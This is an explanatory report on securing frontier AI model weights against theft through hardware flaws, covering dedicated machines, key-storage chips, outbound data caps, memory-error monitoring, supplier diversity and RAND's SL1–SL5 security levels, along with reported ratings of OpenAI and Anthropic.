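Most of the leaks described so far require the attacker's code to run on the same machine as the victim's data. A lab can prevent this by reserving each machine for one trust group, meaning people and programs that may all safely see everything on it. The location of an undiscovered leak then matters much less, whether it is in a cache, a link between GPUs or a component that nobody has thought to test.

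The third of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. At this level, machines that hold weights or their keys should run nothing less secure, and no other organisation should use them. At the fourth level, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, the lab's hardware should have at least its own room. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the fourth level's rules on isolating weights, though a more specialised service might.

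Renting whole servers does not keep out untrusted code that the lab runs itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, is stricter. It puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in an isolated network called a Weight Enclave, which runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Experiments carried out by AI models run outside the enclave.

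Changing the software may be a bigger burden than adding the extra servers. RAND says that popular tools for debugging models or studying their internals give users full access to the weights. It also expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so much outside software. The lab would have to secure these tools or write its own, and its researchers would have to put up with the result.

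Reserved machines also do nothing about a hostile server operator, or about signed code that turns out to be malicious.

### Why clouds share GPUs anyway

The researchers behind GPUThor advise operators not to share a physical GPU between customers who don't trust each other. Cloud providers have a strong commercial reason to do it anyway, which is that many customers can't keep a GPU busy. Suppose that a card costs $2 an hour to run and that five customers each need one 15% of the time, at different moments:

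one shared card: $2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $2.67 per hour of useful work

five separate cards: $2 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $13.33 per hour of useful work

These prices are invented, but a provider would find it hard to give up a fivefold difference. The Next Web reports that "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI, sell shared GPU time by the hour, and that short-term capacity already costs twice as much as long-term. Giving every customer a separate card would raise the price further, which would affect small customers most.

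A frontier lab loses much less by not sharing GPUs with strangers. Its largest models fill many GPUs around the clock, so sharing those would save nothing. Security and savings conflict for its smaller models, its researchers' workstations and its agents' sandboxes, but the lab can keep much of the saving there by sharing GPUs only within a trust group.

### Keys in a separate chip

Even a slow leak can expose a key, so keys need protection that doesn't depend on the main processor. A security chip stores a key and decrypts or signs data itself. If the key never enters the processor's caches or main memory, no flaw there can leak it. Data centres already use such devices, called hardware security modules (HSMs).

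But decrypting a whole model is too much work for a typical security chip. The chip commonly keeps a master key and uses it to unlock a working key, which it passes to a faster processor, and the working key can leak from there. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this by requiring each AI accelerator to have its own protected key store, which the host computer cannot read, and to decrypt data only inside the accelerator. For its highest security level, RAND proposes HSM-like devices that would hold the weights themselves and release only the model's outputs. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

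An intruder who controls the host may not need to steal the key, because they can send the security chip a request that looks legitimate. Attested key release makes this harder by checking which software sent the request. The chip can also log each request and limit how many it answers, and the intruder loses access once the lab shuts them out. This is still much better than having the key stolen, because a stolen key works anywhere.

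Frequently changing keys reduces the value of a slow theft. This is easy for login credentials, which a lab can set to expire within the hour. It is harder for stored weights because the lab has to encrypt the files again. At 2 gigabytes per second, a terabyte takes just over eight minutes, but the lab must do this for every copy and deliver the new key to every server that needs it. A thief who has already copied the encrypted files can still open them with the old key, even after the lab changes it.

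RAND's highest security level also rules out any backup route to the keys, because an attacker could abuse one. A lab that loses a key therefore loses the data encrypted with it. A sensible lab would keep several copies of the data under different keys, and would have to protect every copy.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

GPUBreach read GPU memory fast enough to copy a terabyte in about an hour and a half. An attacker with that much access still has to get the data out of the building, and a lab can make that very slow. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a terabyte takes

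10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

The limit applies no matter how the attacker got hold of the weights, so it works against unknown flaws. It gives the lab three months to notice the intruder.

That figure is optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4-bit weights, so a thief could copy only 4 bits of each weight. Many models also consist of "experts", parts that handle different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size:

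| Outbound limit | Whole terabyte | One tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row shows the cap RAND suggests for its fourth level, which is 5% of the weights' size per year. RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap, such as cables that cannot carry more data. If the limit were a setting on the server, an attacker who took over the server could remove it.

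In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes these limits as "preliminary" and as one of more than 100 security controls, but doesn't give a figure for them. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief who had broken into much of the company's systems would still find it very difficult to remove a model before someone noticed. To set up the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intruders.

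In this early form, the protection relied partly on someone noticing the attack. It was also part of a security standard that did not cover state programmes targeting Anthropic with novel attack chains, and those programmes are the most likely to use a secret hardware flaw. Anthropic has since revised its appendix on weight security, mainly because of developments in offensive hacking, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

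Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical cap on outgoing data that holds even if nobody detects the theft. They assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they don't specify the exact limit.

### What a low limit costs

Legitimate answers have to leave through the same connection. At roughly 4 bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people at 50 tokens per second each. RAND's cap for a one-terabyte model would serve about eight people. Compressing the text would help, but a chatbot with millions of users needs far more bandwidth.

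A lab could serve the public from many protected sites, each with its own limit on how fast data can leave, but an attacker who got into several sites could steal a different part of the model from each. If the attacker got into a hundred sites with a limit of 1 megabit per second at each, every site would need to leak only a hundredth of the model, which would take about 22 hours.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Both views seem reasonable if they are about different systems, since a low limit suits a research cluster used by a few hundred employees and agents but works badly for a public service.

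To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, combining results, or moving systems that use a lot of data inside. They have no good solution for training one model across several sites, which have to exchange enormous updates. Under their rules, each enclave stays in one building, and anything too large for the bandwidth limit travels on encrypted physical media. They speculate that sites could exchange drives daily, but acknowledge that multi-site training may prove infeasible.

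### What an outbound limit does not stop

Even a very strict limit leaves a thief or saboteur several options:

- **Stealing keys.** A 32-byte key passes through RAND's cap in a fiftieth of a second. With a copy of the encrypted files from somewhere else, the thief has the model.
- **Tampering.** Someone who changes the weights in place doesn't need to send anything out. RAND recommends frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a read-only reference copy, and a lab can check the weights in the same way.
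- **Carrying the weights out.** A single drive can hold several terabytes. RAND's strictest option for storage allows data out only on media with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights, and only after several people have approved it.
- **Finding a less protected copy.** RAND warns that weights can still be stolen if less secure copies exist, however good the rest of the security is. An old version on a research server or a copy at a partner's data centre might have no limit at all.

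A limit also can't protect secrets that take up little data. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that people can memorise an algorithm or describe it to someone else, which they can't do with a terabyte of numbers.

Labs can test whether a limit works. RAND suggests placing a program inside the protected network that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. If the program ever succeeds, the lab learns that there is a hole, possibly before an attacker finds it.

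### Counting memory errors

Monitoring memory errors can reveal a new kind of Rowhammer attack because it looks for flipped bits regardless of how they were caused. NVIDIA recommends it for GPUs, and the GPUThor team advises operators to treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress, according to The Next Web.

This requires ECC, which uses some memory and slows the card somewhat. It will also produce false alarms, because memory chips sometimes fail without an attack. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, if one card in 10,000 shows a rise in errors that no attack caused on a given day, staff have ten alarms to investigate. Stopping a card may also interrupt a training run that uses thousands of others. A lab will probably follow the advice only if it can replace a suspect card quickly and examine it later.

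Error counts don't help against side channels, and they can miss the silent errors that matter most. An intruder who controls the host can also falsify what its software reports. At RAND's fourth level, monitoring logs go through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, to a separate network where the intruder cannot edit them. This protects only the entries sent before the intruder took control.

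### When a second supplier helps

Two products from different companies are less likely to have the same flaw. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require the connections between a lab's buildings to have at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that an eavesdropper has to break all of them. The US National Security Agency has a similar "Rule of Two".

The order matters a great deal. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a usable secret flaw in each of two products, and that the chances are independent. If the attacker has to break both, the chance of success is

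0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

But if a lab keeps the same weights on two kinds of server, breaking either is enough:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Buying hardware from two suppliers can nearly double the risk that the weights will be stolen. Having two suppliers still helps the lab keep a service running, because the lab can switch off one kind of server when somebody publishes a flaw in it.

Two products' chances of having a flaw are also rarely independent. Spectre-type flaws affect Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and most server makers share the EDK II firmware code, so buying from different brands may add little protection. Using two products also makes more work for staff, who must learn to manage both. The US standards body NIST, in text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, warns that this added complexity can lead to mistakes. AI accelerators have so few suppliers that a lab may not have much choice.

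### Simple hardware and mathematical proof

Complicated chips have more parts that can interact in ways their designers didn't foresee. A lab needs complicated GPUs, but it can put much simpler hardware between them and the outside world. RAND's fourth security level requires all connections to pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and supports little more than sending the model a question. An attacker who knows of a secret flaw in a general-purpose processor can't use it against a gateway that has no such processor.

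Simple hardware is also easier to verify formally, and RAND's highest security level requires formal verification of the components most critical to protecting the weights. But proving that a circuit's logic is correct doesn't rule out physical flaws, such as radio signals that reveal data or Rowhammer in memory chips.

Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert labour. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to speed this up with AI. The project targets about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up encrypted connections, on a schedule that would be infeasible with manual methods. A modern GPU is vastly more complicated than this code. AI may well reduce the labour enough to make proofs practical for larger designs, but for now it makes sense to start with gateways and key stores.

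RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole facilities designed on these lines, with strict partitions, data diodes and formally verified rules for passing data between partitions. RAND says operators could build them today with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. A commercial lab that updates its products every few weeks would struggle with fixed software, and RAND recommends the design mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

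### What a lab can do now and what takes years

A lab could start on part of every measure this month. The rest depends on chips and buildings that don't exist yet:

| Measure | Can start now | Must be designed in years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved machines | Whole servers, with jobs sorted by trust | Buildings designed around isolated enclaves |
| Key protection | HSMs and short-lived credentials | A protected key store in every accelerator |
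| Outbound limit | Limits on existing network equipment | Training methods that work under a low physical cap |
| Error monitoring | Alerts when corrected errors rise | GPU memory that can repair several flipped bits |
| Varied suppliers | A second encryption device on each link | Software that runs equally well on another company's accelerators |
| Verified hardware | Data diodes and simple gateways | Accelerators with verified security functions |

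Deadlines for chips are the least flexible. Thiergart and colleagues stress that security features have to be in a design before tapeout, when the chipmaker sends it to be manufactured. A lab that asks for a protected key store after the chip goes on sale has to wait for a later generation. The researchers therefore advise labs to negotiate with chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, and to test a sample of the finished accelerators before accepting delivery.

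They aim for labs to be able to reach this level of protection by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

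## What do security levels for frontier labs assume about hardware?

The number of these measures a lab needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the level below. These levels are now the usual way to describe how well a lab protects its weights. They cover flaws in chips in less detail than passwords, software and staff.

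### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

The experts scored how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score describes one operation against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. RAND points out that a route with poor odds becomes more dangerous when many attackers try it. If one operation has a 3% chance of success, for example, and 20 independent operations try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

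1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

RAND used the scores to help assign defences to security levels. A defence against an attack route usually goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight of the 38 routes scored above 1 only for state attackers, so a lab that worries only about criminals and its own staff could postpone defending against those eight.

None of the 38 routes is called "hardware flaws". The flaws in earlier sections belong under several different headings:

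- Side channels have their own entry, which also covers spying on a machine's radio signals, sound or power use.
- LeftoverLocals appears among existing vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and hardware.
- Spectre and its relatives fit best among flaws that vendors know about but have only partly patched.
- The interposers used in TEE.fail and DDRop fit under breaking the physical protection of hardware.
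- A latent hardware vulnerability is a zero-day, which is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about.

RAND placed side channels and LeftoverLocals in their categories, and the other placements are judgements. Because hardware flaws are scattered across the list, a lab could work through it, defend well against most routes, and still never consider what happens if the processor fails to enforce a rule. RAND warns that strong defences in one category do not make up for gaps in another.

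Side channels were among the attack routes the experts disagreed about most. Many thought leaking complete weights this way was infeasible, though RAND adds that an attacker could steal a decryption key instead. The CPU attacks published since support both points.

### What each level asks of the hardware

RAND's overview of the levels contains the following measures on separation, side channels and confidential computing:

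| Level | Attackers it should stop | Separation of the weights | Side channels | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Sensitive data stays inside the company | None listed | None listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system | None listed | None listed |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, simple and restricted interfaces | None listed | None listed |
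| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, specialised hardware on all outside connections | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on stray signals | Required when available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified key components | Added noise and delays, and answers that always take the same time | As at SL4 |

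RAND's assumptions about hardware change most between SL3 and SL4. RAND expects an SL3 lab to face attackers with zero-days, but the lab's main defence is to limit how much code and how many people can reach the weights. It buys its hardware carefully and otherwise relies on it to work as documented. At SL4, the lab should no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware where its security depends on them. It has to build its critical protections into hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres.

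Confidential computing fits awkwardly into this scheme because it runs on general-purpose processors from Intel and AMD. In mid-2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND called it nascent and not ready for production. Researchers have since broken it on current chips from both companies. SL4's other measures, such as heavier guarding of the data centre and a ban on devices near the machines, help against some of these attacks. But a lab could turn on confidential computing, count the measure as done and still be exposed to an operator who alters the server's firmware.

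RAND also requires independent layers of security, so that a thief has to get through all of them. SL3 has two, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. RAND asks for four at SL4 because states may have large numbers of zero-days and other capabilities years ahead of public knowledge. If each of eight layers stops half of all attackers, only one in 256 gets through, or 0.4%. A shared hardware flaw can ruin this calculation. Suppose that all eight layers run on the same model of processor, and that the attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a flaw that defeats every one of them:

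0.1 + 0.9 × 0.004 ≈ 10.4%

Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the processor. These numbers are invented, and a single flaw would rarely defeat eight well-chosen layers. But a lab that counts its layers should check which of them use the same chips.

The experts disagreed much more about the upper levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

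### Which attackers could use the published flaws?

RAND scored attack routes rather than individual flaws, so matching a flaw to a class of attacker takes some guesswork. The access requirements in the table come from the researchers who demonstrated each attack. The last column is a judgement about the least capable attacker who could plausibly use the flaw now that it is public.

| Flaw | Access needed | Least capable plausible attacker |
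|---|---|---|
| Branch Target Reuse | A program on the machine | Criminal group (SL3) |
| L1TF Reloaded | A rented virtual machine on the same old server | Criminal group (SL3) |
| GPUBreach, GPUThor | A program on a vulnerable graphics card | Criminal group (SL3) |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Insider at the cloud company (SL3) or state hackers (SL4) |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a plugged-in device | Insider at the cloud company (SL3) or state hackers (SL4) |
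| TEE.fail, DDRop | Control of the server's software and a short time inside the case | Insider at the cloud company (SL3) or state hackers (SL4) |
| Weights read from a data-centre GPU's emissions | Long physical access and a method nobody has published | Top-priority state operation (SL5) |

Criminals appear high in the table because they can reuse published attacks. Expert researchers found L1TF Reloaded, but a competent programmer with an ordinary cloud account can repeat it on an unpatched server. RAND similarly notes that attacks in general become accessible to more people as others build tools for them. Equipment also gets cheaper, as TEE.fail showed with its second-hand parts.

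Insiders are the hardest attackers to place in RAND's security levels. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. A data-centre technician who can fit an interposer would therefore be an SL3 attacker, yet RAND doesn't call for confidential computing until SL4, and even then Intel and AMD don't promise protection from physical attacks. SL3 requires regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, but a sweep of the room could easily miss a small board under a memory module. RAND adds routine, rigorous inspections of the devices themselves only at SL5.

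Exploiting a hardware flaw before it is published is a different class of attack, because the attacker must first find the flaw, which usually takes specialised staff and a lot of time. RAND expects states to have this capacity. It also warns against judging a state's options by the price of one attack, because an agency that has already paid for the research can reuse the result at little extra cost.

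### Attackers who are years ahead of the public

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes this kind of attacker. The standard comes from a non-profit task force that began work in March 2025 and now includes about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. The acknowledgements thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they may not endorse the whole text.

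The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the attack with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also have access that a state has built up over decades. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of model weights, but the draft also covers sabotage, loss of service and the theft of research secrets.

The assumption about secret knowledge has a good historical precedent. According to RAND, US agencies knew during the Second World War that electronic equipment leaks information through stray signals. The first unclassified paper on the subject appeared about 40 years later, in 1985. Governments studied and used this hardware side channel for decades while most potential victims had never heard of it.

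A lead of only a few years would matter for AI chips too. An attacker three years ahead of published research would have had GPUThor's method in August 2023, almost two years before NVIDIA first advised customers to turn on ECC on the affected cards. Nothing suggests that anyone had the method that early, but nobody defending those cards in 2023 had a reason to treat flipped bits as an attack.

Once a lab takes such attackers seriously, three common forms of reassurance lose much of their value.

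Patches fix only the flaws that somebody has reported, so a lab also has to ask what an attacker would gain from each fully updated server if that server's protections failed.

Acceptance tests have a similar weakness. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to test a sample of new accelerators to check, for example, that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a missing or badly built feature, but a chip with a latent flaw would probably pass because it behaves correctly under every condition the testers thought to try.

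The absence of publicly known attacks is also weak evidence that none have happened. RAND reports that many of its national security experts knew of state operations that had never become public, and that these made up the vast majority of the advanced operations they knew of.

The recommended defenses against all this include measures that still work after other protections have failed, such as the physical cap on outgoing data. They also include cutting the SL5 network off from every outside network. This isolation is hard to maintain. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks that test for leaks find unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

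A network without outside connections can't serve the public. The draft covers training, research and internal use, and is mainly intended for a lab that is close to automating AI research, where a model may be worth more for research than for subscription revenue. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could run its models for users at all under SL5. A lab that follows the draft would have to choose, for each model, between offering it to customers and giving its weights this level of protection.

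### What the draft asks of AI chips

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and several of them concern the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to protect a model even when the server around it is hostile. The features they want labs to write into purchase contracts include:

- **Memory isolation under the chip's own control.** The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may read, and the host cannot overrule it. An attacker who had taken over the CPU with an attack like Skyfall or Mior would then still not reach the weights on the accelerator.
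- **An identity built into the chip.** Each accelerator proves what it is and which firmware it runs, without relying on the host. This should make it harder to pass off one machine's GPU report as another's, as the TEE.fail team did.
- **Encrypted links between accelerators.** A device attached to the cable would record only ciphertext. It could presumably still see how much data passes, which was enough for the NVBleed researchers to recognise programs.
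- **Signed code only.** The accelerator checks a signature before it runs anything, including the small routines that make up a calculation. Most GPU attacks need the attacker's own program on the card, so this would remove their starting point.
- **Tamper protection.** It has to cover the computing cores and memory, where the data is unencrypted, and might erase secrets when it detects an intrusion.

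Outside the chip, the draft calls for shielded racks that cut the power of stray signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. That should prevent a receiver in the next room from picking up the signals, but not a probe inside the rack.

Current products fall short of this list. According to the paper, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected environment on the CPU, and commercial vendors exclude physical attacks. Signatures also don't stop an attacker who controls the host from combining several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the lab could merge them into larger programs that it has checked as a whole. The paper lists whether either method would work for normal AI research as an open question.

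The draft's contract features don't include memory that resists Rowhammer, although flipped bits could undermine several of the others. For instance, GPUBreach changed an instruction in a library that was already in GPU memory, and a signature check before the program starts would not detect a later change. The draft also calls the identity key in each chip "unforgeable", which is true only until someone extracts the key, as TEE.fail did with Intel's.

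These are reasonable criticisms of a first version that is expected to be revised. But they show that new security features are also hardware and can have latent flaws. A lab is safer if it treats each new feature as one more obstacle for the attacker and keeps its older protections.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what it takes to keep out a state like China.

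The ratings concern the theft of models, though the title of Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) might suggest a broader scope. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains that the main worry is that a hostile government could run the stolen models without restrictions, rather than that users' conversations will leak.

Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair because an outsider can't see most of the measures in RAND's levels, so the true level could be higher or lower. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not independently confirm the story.

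Other estimates are close to the reported one. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some still much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. A later RAND report on protecting research secrets suggests that most frontier developers may already follow the practices of the lower levels, which are close to normal industry practice.

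This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates come from a small community that uses the same scale. For example, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, criticised the labs' spending in the Financial Times and is also among the experts thanked in RAND's 2024 report.

Anthropic's own account is better evidence, since the company has little reason to understate its security. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, judged its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The company described sophisticated insiders, and states with chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that Anthropic is investing heavily to reach it.

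### What falls outside everyone's promises

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had a published framework since 2023 that links a model's capabilities to the precautions the company will take. RAND describes such frameworks as commitments to match security to the risk a model poses, often by naming the attackers the company should be able to stop. In 2024 RAND found that these frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic has since become more specific about its controls, but in May 2025 its framework already excluded states with new attack methods from the attackers it aims to stop, and it still did in August 2026.

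This exclusion covers the most worrying use of a latent hardware vulnerability. An unpublished chip flaw known to an intelligence service is a zero-day held by a state, so Anthropic doesn't claim that its current safeguards would stop an attack that used it. NVIDIA's threat model also leaves out side channels and physical attacks, and Intel and AMD leave out interposers. None of these companies promises to stop a technician recruited by a state from fitting an interposer in a server that holds weights.

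Companies are being honest when they state these exclusions, and a promise to stop every attacker would be less believable. But the exclusions also mean that customers and regulators can't count on the published promises, even taken together, for complete protection.

Neuberger thinks the labs could do much more and that governments should require it. Thiergart prefers rewards, and suggested giving labs cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a certain level. Under either approach, somebody has to decide which level a lab has reached, and RAND did not write its levels for that purpose. It says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects labs to adapt them. The first problem would be that labs reject ratings from an inspector without access to their internal systems, as the dispute over RAND's assessments shows.

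An inspector with access to a lab can check whether it encrypts its disks or uses dedicated machines, but nobody can certify that a processor has no undiscovered flaw. A workable rule would have to address the consequences of a flaw instead, such as how much data could leave if a given server were compromised, or how many layers of security depend on one type of chip.

### Staff and software first, or chips first?

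People who agree that the labs are at about SL3 disagree about what to do next. Some think the labs should finish the basics before they spend much on exotic threats. RAND also generally recommends that a lab have mature controls at one level before it invests in the next, because costs rise steeply from level to level.

Past thefts support this view. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about side channels. In 2025 Thiergart said that researchers at AI labs still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, where a thief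 could get them by taking the laptop, without exploiting a processor flaw.

The case for starting on hardware early rests on time. A lab can change its login system in weeks, but it has to ask for a chip feature years ahead, while the chip is still being designed. If a new feature takes three years to reach the market and servers stay in use for five, a request made at the end of 2026 works out as follows:

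- The first accelerators with the feature arrive at the end of 2029.
- The last servers bought without it retire at the end of 2034.

The three years are an assumption, but any similar figure leaves little time before 2028 or 2029, when the task force wants SL5 available. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably already about three years late. She also thought there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so labs would need other safeguards against compromised parts.

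The urgency depends on when states make a lab's weights a top priority. If AI soon does most AI research, as the task force expects, the weights will become much more valuable, and the most capable states will have a reason to use their best secret hardware flaws to steal them. If that takes another decade, a lab could wait for better chips without much danger. An intelligence agency may also prefer phishing emails as long as they work, because using a secret flaw risks revealing it, but the flaw becomes more attractive as ordinary security improves.

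A lab that moves too early also risks pushing chipmakers towards features that researchers later break, as they did with Intel's memory encryption after Intel weakened it to cover large servers. And chipmakers may not listen, since few companies make frontier accelerators and a small lab has little bargaining power.

The two programmes compete less than the argument implies, though. Removing weights from laptops takes security engineers' time, while negotiating over a future chip mostly takes purchasing staff and a few hardware specialists. RAND also makes an exception to its recommended order for advanced measures that take a long time to put in place. A lab that needs to move up several security levels within a few years should identify those measures and start them alongside the basics.

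A lab near SL3 should probably put most of its effort into staff, credentials and software, where real thieves have succeeded and fixes take effect quickly. But it should give chipmakers its hardware requirements now, because asking takes little effort and a missed design cycle can't be recovered. It can also reserve servers for the weights and limit outgoing data on the hardware it already owns, so it shouldn't leave those machines as they are during the long wait for better chips.
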